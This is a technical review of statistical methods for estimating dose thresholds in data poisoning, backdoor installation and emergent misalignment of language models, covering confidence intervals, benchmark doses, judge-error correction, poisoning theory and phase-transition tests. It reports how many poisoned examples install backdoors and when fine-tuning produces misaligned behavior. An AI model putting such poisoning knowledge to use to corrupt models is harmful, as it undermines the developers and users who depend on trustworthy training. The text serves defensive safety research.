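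Guidance on error bars for language models has mostly dealt with clusters of related questions, and error bars for questions alone leave out the differences between training runs. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends clustered standard errors for related questions, such as several about one reading passage. On the reading test DROP, the clustered standard error was 1.34 points, compared with 0.44 for the naive one. Miller treats the questions as a sample from a larger population and the model as fixed. NIST's *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (2026) distinguishes accuracy on the questions in a test from accuracy on all similar questions.

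Asking every model the same questions does help when comparing two doses. In Miller's formula for a paired difference,

SE² = SE_A² + SE_B² − 2r · SE_A · SE_B,

r is the correlation between the two models' scores across questions. If r is 0.5 and the standard errors are equal, pairing halves the variance. It cancels differences between questions, though, and not differences between runs. Comparing many neighbors also calls for a stricter standard. *evalci* (2026), which presents a software package for such intervals, reports that a third of the gaps between neighboring models in one public comparison were not significant after a correction for the number of comparisons.

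### Resampling runs and modeling them

A *cluster bootstrap* estimates uncertainty by resampling whole runs. The researcher draws runs at random with replacement, keeps all the answers from each, recomputes the result, and repeats this thousands of times. The 95% confidence interval is the range covered by the middle 95% of the results.

Resampling runs with replacement fails badly when there are only three. Of the 27 equally likely draws, one is the lowest run three times and another is the highest run three times. Each has a probability of 3.7%, more than the 2.5% that the interval cuts off at each end, so the interval stretches from the lowest run to the highest. If a run is equally likely to land above or below the true average, all three land on the same side a quarter of the time, and the "95%" interval contains the true average only 75% of the time. With one run per dose, the interval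 has no width.

*How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems* (Qiu, 2026) measured the same failure on real test results. SWE-bench Verified has 500 programming tasks from 12 code repositories. When Qiu drew 20 tasks from each of two repositories and resampled whole repositories, the nominal 95% intervals covered the true value 53% of the time. With 40 tasks from one repository, coverage was zero. Ten clusters were still too few on a set of math problems, where coverage was 85%.

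Qiu proposes taking the variation between clusters from earlier results. Widening the ordinary intervals by the square root of a design effect estimated in a pilot brought coverage back to between 93% and 98% for simple success rates. The same correction worked less well for the chance that at least one of 16 attempts succeeds, where coverage was only 76% in the most concentrated design.

Researchers who study doses can borrow in the same way, from a pilot with many runs or from the other doses in the sweep. Lelle's 30 runs at ten doses leave 20 degrees of freedom for estimating the spread between runs, compared with two at any single dose. A *hierarchical model* does this borrowing as part of the fit. In the beta-binomial version, each run has its own rate of bad answers rᵢ, scattered around the curve R(d):

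rᵢ ~ Beta(φR(dᵢ), φ(1 − R(dᵢ))), and kᵢ ~ Binomial(nᵢ, rᵢ),

where kᵢ is the number of bad answers out of nᵢ and φ controls how closely the runs follow the curve. The correlation is ρ = 1/(1 + φ), so ρ = 0.1 means φ = 9. Where the curve is at 50%, runs then have a standard deviation of 16 points. As φ approaches zero, each run ends near 0% or 100%, so the model can also describe all-or-nothing outcomes.

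In *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals With Fewer Than a Few Hundred Datapoints*, Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) compared interval methods on simulated test results. For clustered questions, only a Bayesian beta-binomial model had the right coverage at every sample size. Clustered standard errors, the method Miller recommends, gave coverage that was too low on small datasets. The usual interval, which is based on the central limit theorem (CLT), also has zero width when every answer is the same, which happens often at low doses.

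With three runs, however, a Bayesian answer depends heavily on the prior. Bowyer and colleagues' prior for φ puts only about 0.01% probability on values of ρ below 0.1. That may suit their simulations, but a prior based on earlier runs would be better for corruption studies.

Beta-binomial models can also be hard to fit when rates are exactly 0% or 100%. In simulations at those extremes, *Knowing When to Stop* (2026) counted 73,646 divergences (numerical failures) with a beta-binomial model, about 9,200 times as many as with a logit-normal model, which assumes that the log-odds of each run's rate follow a normal distribution. The beta-binomial model had more failures even though the data were simulated from a beta-binomial process, which gave it an advantage.

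*HiBayES* (Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues, 2025) is software from the UK AI Security Institute for fitting models with several such levels, including cases with fewer than 20 data points. Luettgau and colleagues point out that an estimate without its uncertainty is little help near a safety limit. If the limit is 25%, it would be wrong to treat 24.9% as harmless and 25.1% as dangerous. A study of criterion crossings can avoid this problem by reporting, for each dose, the probability that the expected response exceeds the criterion.

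### When no run is corrupted

When a claim is based on how many runs meet a stated criterion for corruption, the exact (Clopper–Pearson) interval can be calculated without estimating ρ. If 2 of 4 runs meet the criterion, the 95% interval for the true share is 7% to 93%.

If none of m runs is corrupted, the one-sided 95% upper limit is the share p at which a clean sweep would still happen 5% of the time. Solving (1 − p)ᵐ = 0.05 gives

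p = 1 − 0.05^(1/m).

| Runs at one dose, none corrupted | True share of corrupted runs could be as high as |
|---|---|
| 1 | 95% |
| 3 | 63% |
| 4 | 53% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 20 | 14% |
| 59 | 5% |

A dose that corrupted no models in three runs might therefore still corrupt most models. Souly and colleagues found that 100 poisoned documents failed in all three runs of each of their eight settings, so the upper limit on the probability of corruption in each setting is 63%. If all eight settings share one probability, the 24 failures lower the limit to 12%.

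Pallakonda and colleagues varied the number of poisoned examples from 25 to 3,181 and the number of clean examples from 795 to 3,181. They counted a backdoor as installed if its attack success rate reached 90%. No run with fewer than 750 poisoned examples met that standard, and installation became common at about 1,000.

Pooling the failures below 750 gives a tight upper limit on the probability of installation only at the lowest dose. If more poison never makes installation less likely, the probability is smallest at that dose, so every failure at a higher dose is also evidence about it. Failures at lower doses don't limit the probability at higher doses in this way. The probability could be near zero at 25 examples and 40% at the last dose before 750, and only the runs at that last dose bear directly on the 40%. Four failures there would leave an upper limit of 53%.

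Pallakonda and colleagues decline to give an installation probability for each combination of counts, citing the 7% to 93% interval. Their intervals would also leave out variation from the choice of poisoned examples, because runs with the same poisoned count used the same examples, and each larger set contained the smaller ones.

Exact confidence intervals weaken one of their arguments for counting examples rather than measuring the poisoned fraction. Training installed a backdoor in 22 of 48 runs with 25–35% poisoned data, but in only 6 of 17 runs with 35–45%. They present this dip as a sign that the fraction is the wrong axis, but the intervals are 31% to 61% and 14% to 62%, so it could easily be chance. The failures below 750 examples, even when nearly half of the data was poisoned, are better evidence.

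### An interval for the midpoint

When responses are graded and several doses fall inside the rise, we can compute confidence intervals for the curve's midpoint and steepness. The logistic curve is a straight line in log-odds, logit R(d) = α + b·d, with steepness b and midpoint m = −α/b. The midpoint is therefore estimated as a ratio of two estimates.

The *delta method* approximates the ratio by a straight line near the estimates. With V_α and V_b for their variances and C for their covariance,

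Var(m) ≈ (V_α + 2mC + m²V_b)/b².

*Fieller's method* avoids that approximation. It tests each possible midpoint m by asking whether the fitted log-odds at that dose differ significantly from zero, and it keeps every m that passes:

(α + b·m)² ≤ t²(V_α + 2mC + m²V_b),

where t is the critical value, 1.96 for a large sample.

The least-squares line through the log-odds of Lelle's ten averages puts the midpoint at 17.9 examples. With t = 2.31 (eight degrees of freedom), the delta method gives an interval from 17.1 to 18.7, and Fieller's method gives an interval from 17.0 to 18.7. The intervals are nearly the same because the slope is more than nine standard errors from zero.

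If the scatter around the line were five times as large, the slope would be only 1.9 standard errors from zero. The delta method would still give a finite interval, from 13.9 to 21.9. Fieller's interval would correctly include every dose, because a curve that might be flat might have no midpoint. Both methods assume that the curve is logistic. An interval for the location of a jump would also have to account for the search used to find it.

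### A slope with no upper limit

The *profile likelihood* works better for the slope. For each possible slope b, the researcher chooses the other parameters to maximize the log-likelihood and records that maximum. The 95% interval contains every slope whose recorded value is within 1.92 of the overall maximum.

In Lelle's finer sweep, which has intermediate responses at every dose, the slope is bounded above and below. The least-squares line gives a slope between 0.30 and 0.50 per example, so the transition is 9 to 15 examples wide.

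The coarse sweep has no intermediate responses, so its likelihood never falls as the curve gets steeper. With a free baseline and a ceiling of 100%, the confidence interval for the slope has a lower limit of about 0.48 per example and no upper limit. Ordinary fitting software doesn't make this clear. It raises the slope until it meets a stopping rule, then reports a large estimate with a meaningless standard error.

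The interval's lower limit is wrong too. It is too high to include 0.40, the slope that the finer sweep later found, because the calculation treats the 60 answers from a run as independent. Dividing the log-likelihood by 6.9, the design effect for 60 answers at ρ = 0.1, lowers the limit to about 0.28, which allows a transition up to 16 examples wide. This correction is rough because runs probably vary less at the lowest doses than in the middle of the rise.

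The coarse sweep shows that success rose from near zero to near 100% between 10 and 25 examples, with a slope of at least 0.28 per example. It does not support reporting "a sharp transition at about 17 examples", because the midpoint could be anywhere in that range.

### Why toxicologists moved to the benchmark dose

Toxicologists long summarized an experiment by its *no-observed-adverse-effect level*, or NOAEL, the highest tested dose without evidence of harm. *Guidance on the use of the benchmark dose approach in risk assessment* (More, Bampidis and colleagues, 2022), written for the European Food Safety Authority, describes its flaws. The NOAEL has to be one of the doses tested, and a small or noisy study misses effects and so yields a higher "safe" dose.

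Suppose a dose of a chemical harms 30% of animals, and no animals in the control group are harmed. With 10 animals per group, 3 harmed against 0 gives a one-sided p-value of 0.11, so the dose counts as a no-observed-adverse-effect level (NOAEL). With 50 per group, 15 against 0 gives a p-value below 0.0001, so the same dose no longer counts as one.

The problem is worse still when the data are counts of training runs. With three clean-data runs and three at some dose of poison, Fisher's exact test gives a two-sided p-value of 0.10 even if all three poisoned runs are corrupted and no clean one is. Such a study could never detect an effect at the usual 5% level, so its NOAEL would always be the highest dose tested. Statements that "nothing happens below" some dose are informal NOAELs and have the same faults.

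The *benchmark dose*, or BMD, is the dose at which a fitted curve reaches a chosen change in response. Regulators normally start from its lower confidence limit, the BMDL. A weak study has a wider interval and therefore a lower BMDL, so it now counts against the chemical instead of in its favor. In the EPA's *Benchmark Dose Technical Guidance* (2012), the US Environmental Protection Agency uses a one-sided 95% limit. For yes-or-no outcomes it asks researchers always to report the dose for 10% *extra risk*,

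extra risk = (R(d) − R₀)/(1 − R₀),

because 10% is near the smallest effect that most animal cancer studies can detect. It isn't a verdict that 10% is acceptable, and regulators often choose a lower level.

To apply the method, EPA requires a dose-related trend and prefers at least one dose that produces a response near the chosen level. It uses the NOAEL instead when no curve describes the data adequately. More and colleagues now recommend averaging over a set of curves with Bayesian weights, since several curves may fit equally well. They measure the uncertainty in the benchmark dose by the ratio of its upper limit to its lower limit.

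### Estimating a tolerable amount of poison

The same calculation gives a tolerable number of poisoned examples. The table shows the results for Lelle's finer sweep, using a logistic in the dose and a Hill curve, each fitted to the log-odds of the ten averages. Both curves run from 0% to 100%, so extra risk equals the attack success rate. The lower limits are one-sided, at 95% confidence, and come from Fieller's method.

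| Accepted attack success | Logistic: estimate | Logistic: lower limit | Hill: estimate | Hill: lower limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 12.4 examples | 10.5 | 13.3 examples | 11.8 |
| 1% | 6.4 | 3.1 | 9.7 | 7.9 |
| 0.1% | 0.6 | none | 7.1 | 5.3 |

A developer who could accept 10% attack success would tolerate 10 poisoned examples under the more cautious curve. At 1%, the two curves' limits differ by more than three examples, and at 0.1% one limit is zero and the other is five. Each interval is calculated as if its own curve were right, so neither includes this difference. The whole table is extrapolation, because the lowest dose in the finer sweep had 31% success, far above all three levels. Lelle's single run at 10 examples had 1.7% success. The Hill curve predicts 1.3% there and the logistic curve predicts 4%, but one run isn't enough to tell which curve is better.

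Calling such a dose tolerable takes several more assumptions:

- **The average is what matters.** A regulator protects a population, but a developer may release a single model, which can be much worse than the average.
- **The poison is typical.** An attacker can choose stronger examples than the ones in the study.
- **The model and the training recipe stay the same.** Ten examples gave 85% success in Lelle's larger Qwen model. Regulators allow for differences between species and between individuals, and nobody has established a comparable margin for models.
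- **More poison never does less harm.** More and colleagues limit the method to such curves, which rules out the rise and fall that Clarke and colleagues found.
- **The test can detect the harm.** For a backdoor, the prompts have to contain the trigger.

### Correcting for the judge's errors

All these intervals take the labels on the answers as correct, but a judge model makes mistakes. Let θ be the true share of bad answers, q₁ the judge's *sensitivity* (the share of bad answers it flags) and q₀ its *specificity* (the share of good answers it passes). The share it flags is then, on average,

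p = q₁θ + (1 − q₀)(1 − θ).

Solving for θ gives the Rogan–Gladen correction, named after the epidemiologists who published it in 1978:

θ = (p + q₀ − 1)/(q₀ + q₁ − 1).

Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025) show in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* that uncorrected scores are too high when the true rate is low and too low when it is high. A judge with 80% sensitivity and 97% specificity flags 3% of answers when none is bad and 80% when all are, so the measured curve is compressed into that range.

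If the two error rates are the same at every dose, the resulting compression of the observed curve can't create a jump or move an existing one. A logistic fitted with a free floor and ceiling keeps the same midpoint and slope parameter. The criterion crossing moves, however, because the observed curve reaches 5% at a dose where the true rate is only 2.6%.

The correction has its own uncertainty, because q₀ and q₁ come from a limited number of answers that people have labeled. With m₀ good and m₁ bad answers in that calibration set, Lee and colleagues give

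Var(θ) ≈ [p(1 − p)/n + (1 − θ)²q₀(1 − q₀)/m₀ + θ²q₁(1 − q₁)/m₁]/(q₀ + q₁ − 1)².

Suppose the judge above flags 5% of 1,200 answers, and its error rates come from 100 good and 100 bad answers. The corrected rate is 2.6%, with a margin of about ±4.5 points, so the data are compatible with no misbehavior. Testing more answers would barely narrow this margin, because most of the uncertainty comes from the 100 good answers used to measure specificity. With 1,000 good answers, the margin shrinks to ±2.1 points. Lee and colleagues recommend a small pilot to decide how to divide the labels between good and bad answers, and at low doses most should go to good answers.

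The first term in the formula still assumes independent answers. If the 1,200 answers come from three runs with ρ = 0.1, n should be 29, and the margin grows to about ±11 points. An error in the measured specificity shifts every dose in the same direction, so it affects the estimated safe dose more than the evidence for a jump.

The correction fails when the judge's error rates change with the dose. Bad answers may be mild and easy to miss at low doses and blatant at high doses. Suppose sensitivity rises from 40% to 95% as the true rate rises from 10% to 30%, with specificity still at 97%. The flagged share goes from 6.7% to 30.6%, so a threefold increase looks more than 4.5-fold. People would have to label answers from several doses to catch this, because a calibration set from only the most corrupted models would make the judge look reliable at every dose.

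## What would make a threshold real: theory and its testable signs

Measurements at a few doses cannot establish a jump unless something outside the data limits how steep a smooth curve could be. A theory of how bad data changes a model might provide that limit. It would also predict how a threshold moves when researchers change the size of the model, the length of training, or the order of good and bad data.

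### The least poison that can reach a given model

Lu, Kamath and Yu (2023) proved in *Exploring the Limits of Model-Targeted Indiscriminate Data Poisoning Attacks* that some attacks have an exact minimum dose. The attacker picks target weights that classify badly and adds poisoned examples so that ordinary training ends at those weights.

Training settles where the *gradient*, the average push that the data exerts on the weights, is zero. Let g_clean(w) be the average push of the clean examples at the target weights w, g_poison(w) that of the poisoned examples, and λ the poisoned share of the data. The attacker can reach w only if

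(1 − λ) · g_clean(w) + λ · g_poison(w) = 0.

The poison has to cancel the push of the clean data. If one poisoned example can push only so hard, canceling takes a minimum number of them. In logistic regression, which sorts inputs into two classes by a weighted sum, the opposing push along the direction of w can't exceed about 0.28 per example. The minimum ratio of poisoned to clean examples is therefore

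τ = max(0, w · g_clean(w) / 0.28).

When the amount of poison is below τ, no choice of poisoned examples can make training produce the target parameters w. In least-squares regression, a poisoned example's gradient grows without limit as its error grows, so any amount of poison can produce any target parameters, and there is no threshold.

Lu and colleagues checked the formula with logistic regression on a toy dataset of four tight clusters of points. Every target they tried misclassified every point, and their attack cut accuracy from 100% to 0% only when the ratio reached τ. The clusters probably explain some of the sharpness of that drop, because moving the boundary past a cluster changes the predictions for all its points at about the same time.

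Reaching exact target weights can require a minimum dose of poison even when behavior changes without a jump. For example, suppose a model consists of one number, the average of its training data. If the clean data are all 0 and a poisoned value can be at most 1, an attacker needs at least 20% poison to reach a target of 0.2 and at least 30% to reach 0.3. Every target has a strict threshold, but the highest average the attacker can reach rises linearly with the poisoned share.

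The experiments on image classifiers show the same thing. The table gives the loss of accuracy in percentage points. The first two columns of results are for handwritten digits, and the last is for small color photographs.

| Poisoned examples per 100 clean ones | Logistic regression | Small convolutional network | ResNet-18 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 23.0 | 9.6 | 13.7 |
| 10 | 63.8 | 20.1 | 16.4 |
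| 100 | 67.0 | 23.8 | 18.3 |
| At τ (115, 98 and 129) | 69.7 | 23.8 | 20.0 |
| Target weights written in directly | 70.9 | 24.8 | 21.7 |

For logistic regression, τ is 115 poisoned examples per 100 clean ones, but 10 per 100 did 90% of the target's damage. These values of τ come from the two-class formula, which predicted the results better than the limit Lu and colleagues proved for ten classes. That limit is about a quarter as large (29 per 100 for logistic regression), and most of the damage still happens well below it.

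The theorem is less informative about language models because, for neural networks, its condition is necessary but may not be sufficient, and it assumes that training continues until the gradient vanishes. The theorem may also set almost no minimum for a backdoor. Clean data rarely contains the trigger, so training on it barely corrects weights that cause misbehavior only after the trigger, and τ would be close to zero. That would fit Souly and colleagues' finding that the poisoned fraction needed for a backdoor keeps shrinking as the amount of clean data grows.

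### A theory with power laws and no break

For damage to a model's predictions of clean text, Halder and colleagues derive a whole curve rather than a minimum dose.

Their square law for the smooth case has a simple explanation. A small poisoned fraction ε shifts the weights by an amount proportional to ε. The clean model sits at the bottom of a valley in the clean loss, where the ground is level, so a small shift raises the loss by an amount proportional to the square of the shift. For a model with one weight,

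damage ≈ ½ · G · (ε · g/H)²,

where g is the difference between the push of the poison and that of the clean data, H is the curvature of the training loss, and G is the curvature of the loss on clean test data. Their language models gave exponents other than 2, so some assumption behind this formula must fail.

Their solvable model drops the smoothness. It is a regression with P unknown coefficients and D training examples, in which rare, very large values carry much of the useful signal. The chance that a value exceeds u is u^(−q), so a smaller q means more extreme values. The learner cuts off values above a cap u. A low cap discards clean signal and a high cap lets more of the poison through, so the best cap balances the two errors. The result depends on how much data there is per coefficient:

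- **Scarce data** (P/D stays fixed as the dose shrinks): the error is K · u^(−q) + C · ε · u², and at the best cap it is proportional to ε^(q/(q+2)).
- **Ample data** (P/D goes to zero before the dose does): the error is (A · u^(−(q−1)) + B · ε · u)², and at the best cap it is proportional to ε^(2−2/q).

When data is scarce, a poisoned example affects a coefficient that has few clean examples to outweigh it, so the dose determines how many coefficients go badly wrong. When data is ample, the poisoned examples are spread thinly across all the coefficients. For q = 2, the exponents are 0.5 and 1, and simulations matched both.

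In both regimes, the damage rises continuously from zero without a break, and only the exponent changes. Cutting the poison to a tenth divides the damage by about 3.2 if the exponent is 0.5, by 10 if it is 1, and by 100 if it is 2. With an exponent of 0.5, the curve is steepest at zero, so the smallest doses do the most damage per unit of poison. With an exponent of 2, the curve starts out flat, which can look like a threshold on a plot with linear axes.

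The theory does allow a bend on a plot with two logarithmic axes. Halder and colleagues also give an approximate account of language-model training. If the training data and test data differ enough, the damage after training time T is roughly

Γ · ε · T^γ + ½ · ε² · T^(2γ),

where Γ measures the mismatch and γ is a positive constant. The linear term dominates at low doses and the quadratic term at high ones, so the slope on the plot goes from 1 to 2 around ε = 2Γ/T^γ. Someone could mistake the bend for a threshold, but it is only the place where one smooth term overtakes another, and longer training moves it to lower doses. This account relies on assumptions about language models that nobody has established. It also concerns clean text, so a backdoor could still switch on abruptly while the damage to clean text follows a power law.

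### When a small share is not worth learning

Limited capacity is a more promising source of a real dose threshold. In *Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition*, Gu, Lyu and colleagues (2025) studied how it affects the learning of facts rather than corruption. They trained models on web text mixed with invented biographies and tested how many of the biographical facts the models could complete exactly.

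One series of experiments used models with 70 million parameters, 320,000 biographies and 32 billion training tokens. Accuracy stayed near zero when biographies made up 10% to 25% of the data, and began to climb steadily only above 30%. The loss on held-out data also showed a transition, so exact-match scoring was not the cause. Gu and colleagues then trained a model on data with 20% biographies for 16 times as long. Each biography appeared about 3,000 times, but the model still learned almost none of them.

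They explain this by treating the model as packing a knapsack. A model with capacity M can spend it on web text or on facts, and it does best by spending each unit where it lowers the total loss most. Suppose the loss on web text contains a term A · M^(−α), so that one more unit of capacity lowers it by αA · M^(−α−1). Let r be the biographies' share of the data and p the frequency of each fact within the biographies. The facts are worth learning only if

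r · p > (1 − r) · αA · M^(−α−1).

For small shares, the critical r is therefore proportional to 1/(p · M^(α+1)). In an experiment with facts of different frequencies, the critical frequency fell as a power of model size, with an exponent of 1.15, close to the predicted 1.28.

With this power law, the formula gives a kink rather than the sudden change that Gu and colleagues describe. Just above the critical share, the model moves only a little capacity to the facts, because each unit it takes from web text raises the loss on web text more than the last. It learns all the facts once r/(1 − r) has risen by a factor of (M/(M − H))^(α+1), where H is the capacity that the facts need. That is a 14% increase if the facts need 10% of the model's capacity, and a 1.3% increase if they need 1%. A simple bad habit that needs hardly any capacity would therefore go from absent to fully learned over a range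 too narrow for most experiments to resolve.

Poisoning studies could test this mechanism, which implies that larger models should have lower critical shares. If a backdoor behaved like a single fact, its critical frequency would fall with model size as M^(−1.28). In Souly and colleagues' pretraining runs, the amount of data grew roughly in proportion to model size, so the required number of poisoned documents would fall as M^(−0.28), or by a factor of 2.4 between their smallest and largest models. The gap between their doses of 100 and 250 documents could hide a change of up to a factor of 2.5, so the results neither support nor exclude the prediction.

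If limited capacity causes a threshold, then fewer distinct examples, each repeated more often, should also work better at the same share. With a 410-million-parameter model, keeping only half of 1.28 million biographies raised accuracy from near zero to 37%. Keeping 56% raised it to 40%, but keeping 62.5% left it near zero. In contrast, Clarke and colleagues' Gemma students learned from many distinct lists but not from fewer lists repeated more often, so limited capacity probably doesn't explain that threshold.

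### Thresholds that come from a race

A sharp threshold can also arise in a model with spare capacity. In *Differential learning kinetics govern the transition from memorization to generalization*, Nguyen and Reddy (2024) trained small transformers to label items. Each prompt contained a labeled copy of the item, so a model could either memorize the labels in its weights or learn to look them up in the prompt.

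The models memorized when trained on far fewer than about 10,000 distinct items and learned to look up when trained on far more. Near 10,000, the result depended on the seed, and few runs ended in between. Nguyen and Reddy attribute the threshold to a race between memorizing and learning the lookup. Memorizing takes longer when there are more items, but if it finishes early, almost no error remains for the model to learn the lookup from. In their theory, the time needed to learn the lookup is exponentially sensitive to the initial weights, which explains why seeds near the threshold split into two groups.

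All-or-nothing outcomes therefore fit a race as well as a lasting difference between two kinds of trained model. Training for longer can separate the two explanations. In *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers*, Gibson, Cui and Reddy (2026) studied a similar task with sequences from K different random processes. They found two thresholds in K, and more training removed only the lower one. Between the lower threshold and the upper one, K₂, a general method won the race against memorization, but the models eventually memorized anyway. The general method lasted longer as K approached K₂, roughly in proportion to 1/(K₂ − K)². Above K₂, the model apparently could not store the processes at all, and the general method stayed.

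### Abrupt changes during training

Emergent misalignment can appear suddenly within a single training run. According to *An Emergent Mirage* (Rao, Gong and colleagues, 2026), Turner and colleagues (2025) reported a sharp transition between aligned and misaligned behavior when they fine-tuned models through a rank-1 adapter, a small add-on that can change a weight matrix in only one direction.

Researchers can look for such a transition inside the model by checking whether the adapter's weights suddenly change course. They compute the cosine of the angle between v(t + 5) − v(t) and v(t − 5) − v(t), where v(t) is the adapter's direction at step t. A value of −1 means the weights are moving in a straight line, and +1 means they have reversed course.

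Rao and colleagues tried this on a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model trained on risky financial advice. The cosine spiked at about step 200, but the spike did not coincide with a change in misalignment, and it did not recur when they later trained the model on safe advice and then on risky advice again. They did reproduce the misbehavior, but they did not find a reliable internal sign of when it starts.

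The abruptness also depends on how researchers measure training progress. In most of Zhang and colleagues' experiments, misalignment rose logarithmically as the loss on the training data fell. In some runs the loss dropped quickly and then leveled off, so a gradual relationship with the loss will look sudden when plotted against training steps. The number of steps also depends on the training method. In Wang and colleagues' runs, misalignment appeared in far fewer steps with ordinary fine-tuning than with reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding its answers.

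When every run trains for the same number of steps, a sudden change during training can be mistaken for a threshold in dose. Suppose misbehavior appears as soon as a model has seen 300 bad examples, and each batch has 10 examples. If a share f of the data is bad, the change comes at step 30/f. An experiment that stops every run at step 100 will find clean models below a 30% share and corrupted ones above it. The jump in the plot is real for that training recipe, but any nonzero share of bad data would corrupt the model if training ran long enough.

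Now suppose there is a true minimum share f_c, and that the change takes longer and longer to arrive as the share comes down toward it:

steps needed = B / (f − f_c)^ν.

The table compares the two cases, using f_c = 20%, B = 10 and ν = 1 for the true minimum.

| Length of training | Apparent threshold if bad examples simply add up | Apparent threshold if the true minimum is 20% |
|---|---|---|
| 100 steps | 30% | 30% |
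| 200 steps | 15% | 25% |
| 400 steps | 7.5% | 22.5% |
| 1,600 steps | 1.9% | 20.6% |

The cases are identical at 100 steps and easy to tell apart at 400. If a backdoor needs a certain number of poisoned updates, as Souly and colleagues suggest, the results should look something like the middle column. Gu and colleagues' results with biographies look more like the last column. When the share of biographies, r, was above 40%, the number of steps their models needed was proportional to 1/r, as it would be if exposures simply added up. Below that, the number of steps grew much faster than 1/r as the share fell, perhaps faster than exponentially.

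Some runs will not have changed by the time training stops. Leaving them out makes the change seem to come earlier than it does, especially at low doses, where most of the slow runs are. *Quantifying the Memorization-to-Generalization Transition* (2026) handles this with survival analysis, which medical researchers use for patients who are still alive when a study ends. The paper studies *grokking*, in which a model first memorizes its training examples and only much later learns the general rule. Of 356 runs, 59 had not made this change by the end of training, and the analysis counted each one as changing at some unknown later step.

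### Whether the rise narrows as the system grows

Physicists have a stricter test for a phase transition. The response is smooth in any finite system, however steep it looks, but in a real transition the rise gets narrower as the system grows and would become a true break in an infinitely large one. *Construction of a Neural Network with Temperature-Dependent Recall Patterns* (2026) gives a simple example, a simulated memory network that switches between two stored patterns as its temperature changes. The switch was gradual in a network of size 10 and abrupt in one of size 30.

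For a response between 0 and 1, a simple scaling formula is

R(d, N) = F((d − d_c) · N^(1/ν)),

where N is the size of the system, d_c is the critical dose, ν is a positive constant, and F is a single smooth curve that holds for every size. The formula makes three predictions:

1. The transition width is proportional to N^(−1/ν). If ν = 2, a system four times as large has a rise half as wide.
2. The curves for different sizes all cross at d_c.
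3. Plotting the response against (d − d_c) · N^(1/ν) puts the results for all sizes on one curve, which physicists call *data collapse*.

In a smooth crossover, which is not a phase transition, the width stops shrinking at some size.

It isn't obvious what N should be for a language model. The number of parameters is the natural candidate, but Bi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Grokking as a Falsifiable Finite-Size Transition*, argue against it because a wider or deeper network is a different kind of system rather than a larger version of the same one. Lelle's comparison of two Qwen models is also ambiguous, because the larger model's rise was narrower when measured in examples but wider when measured in multiples of the dose, and two sizes are too few to establish a trend anyway.

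The amount of data is another candidate. If only random differences in strength among the bad examples blur the rise, quadrupling the critical number of bad examples halves the width of the rise relative to the critical dose, which corresponds to ν = 2. Researchers could vary the size of the whole training set while keeping the model fixed, but they would also need to decide whether to hold the number of passes over the data or the number of training steps constant.

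Answer length can produce a false positive. Under exact-match scoring, the success rate is p^L, where p is the accuracy per token and L is the number of tokens in the answer. For a 10-token answer, success rises from 10% to 90% as p goes from 0.794 to 0.990. For a 50-token answer, the same rise takes place between 0.955 and 0.998. The width of this rise shrinks almost exactly in proportion to 1/L, as in a phase transition. But the curves never cross at a common point between p = 0 and p = 1, because a longer answer is always harder to get right, and the midpoint moves toward p = 1 as L grows. A narrowing rise is therefore not enough to establish a threshold unless the curves also cross at a shared point.

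Bi and colleagues give an example of a full test. They trained a fixed small transformer to add numbers on a clock with p hours, so that with p = 7, for example, 5 + 4 gives 2. The size of the system was p, and the dose was the share of all p² possible sums that the model saw in training. They measured how strongly the model's internal activity was concentrated in a few directions, rather than its accuracy.

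They used 13 values of p, 10 shares and 50 seeds for each combination, which comes to 6,500 runs for addition alone. The rise became narrower as p grew. To locate the crossing, they compared a ratio of averages across seeds,

U = 1 − ⟨m⁴⟩ / (3⟨m²⟩²),

where m is the measure of concentration. The curves of U for different p crossed near a training share of 0.39. A follow-up with 3,300 runs close to the transition put the crossing at 0.42 and reduced the spread between crossings from 0.057 to 0.019.

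They also checked whether the peak in the variation between seeds kept growing with p, as it would in a phase transition, or leveled off. Continued growth fit better by 11.4 AIC points in the main experiment and 16.8 in the follow-up. But they could not tell whether the transition was a jump or a continuous change. For the largest values of p, U dipped below zero, which suggests a jump, but the runs did not form the two clusters that a jump should produce.

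Other studies of grokking make it doubtful that such narrowing is universal. *Unified View of Grokking, Double Descent and Emergent Abilities* (2024) varied network size and averaged results over 11 seeds per setting. Larger networks needed fewer training examples to generalize, but networks of every size generalized only partly over a range about 1,000 examples wide. *Weight Decay Regimes in Grokking Transformers* (2026) included 210 small-scale runs and models of up to 85 million parameters, but it describes its grid as insufficient for a full data collapse because the comparison across sizes covered only three values of the setting it varied. Wang (2026), in *Grokking as Dimensional Phase Transition in Neural Networks*, compared eight model sizes but studied a transition in training time rather than in the amount of data.

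No study of poisoning or harmful fine-tuning appears to have run the size test. Until one does, "phase transition" in this field describes only the shape of a curve. Passing the test would not by itself establish a safe dose for a real model. *Discontinuous BBP transitions* (2026) studies when a signal emerges from a large noisy matrix. In theory this happens at a critical signal strength, but when the signal emerges with a jump, finite matrices can reveal part of it at lower strengths. Bad data could likewise begin to affect a real model below the threshold calculated for an infinitely large one.

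### Adding bad data and taking it away

Some systems show *hysteresis*, meaning that they switch at one level when a pressure increases and switch back at a lower level when it decreases. If model corruption had hysteresis, a corrupted model would not recover through further training on a dataset cleaned to just below the dose that corrupted it.

A standard equation shows how it arises. Let x describe the state of a model, negative when it is aligned and positive when it is corrupted, and let the percentage of bad data d push it as follows:

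dx/dt = (d − 30)/20 + x − x³.

If the dose rises slowly from zero, x stays negative until d reaches 37.7 and then jumps to a positive value. If the dose then falls, x stays positive until d drops to 22.3. Between those doses both states are stable, and the starting point determines which one the model ends in. Separate runs with slightly different starting points could therefore form two clusters at the same dose.

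Hysteresis is evidence of a jump rather than a kink. *Prisoner's Dilemma with Semi-synchronous Updates* (2009) notes that magnets show hysteresis when a changing magnetic field causes a discontinuous transition, but not when a changing temperature causes a continuous one. Finding no hysteresis would therefore not rule out a kink. *Cascade of phase transitions in the training of Energy-based models* (2024) attributes hysteresis to the coexistence of two separate groups of states, which lets a system stay in its old group for a while after the other has become more favorable.

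Grokking shows a similar dependence on history. In *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency* (2023), a model trained from scratch reached about 70% test accuracy with roughly 2,000 examples. Models that had already learned the rule before continuing training on a smaller dataset still had about 70% accuracy with only 800 to 1,000 examples. But the accuracy of these retrained models changed smoothly with dataset size, so a gap between the two accuracy curves does not necessarily mean there is a jump in either.

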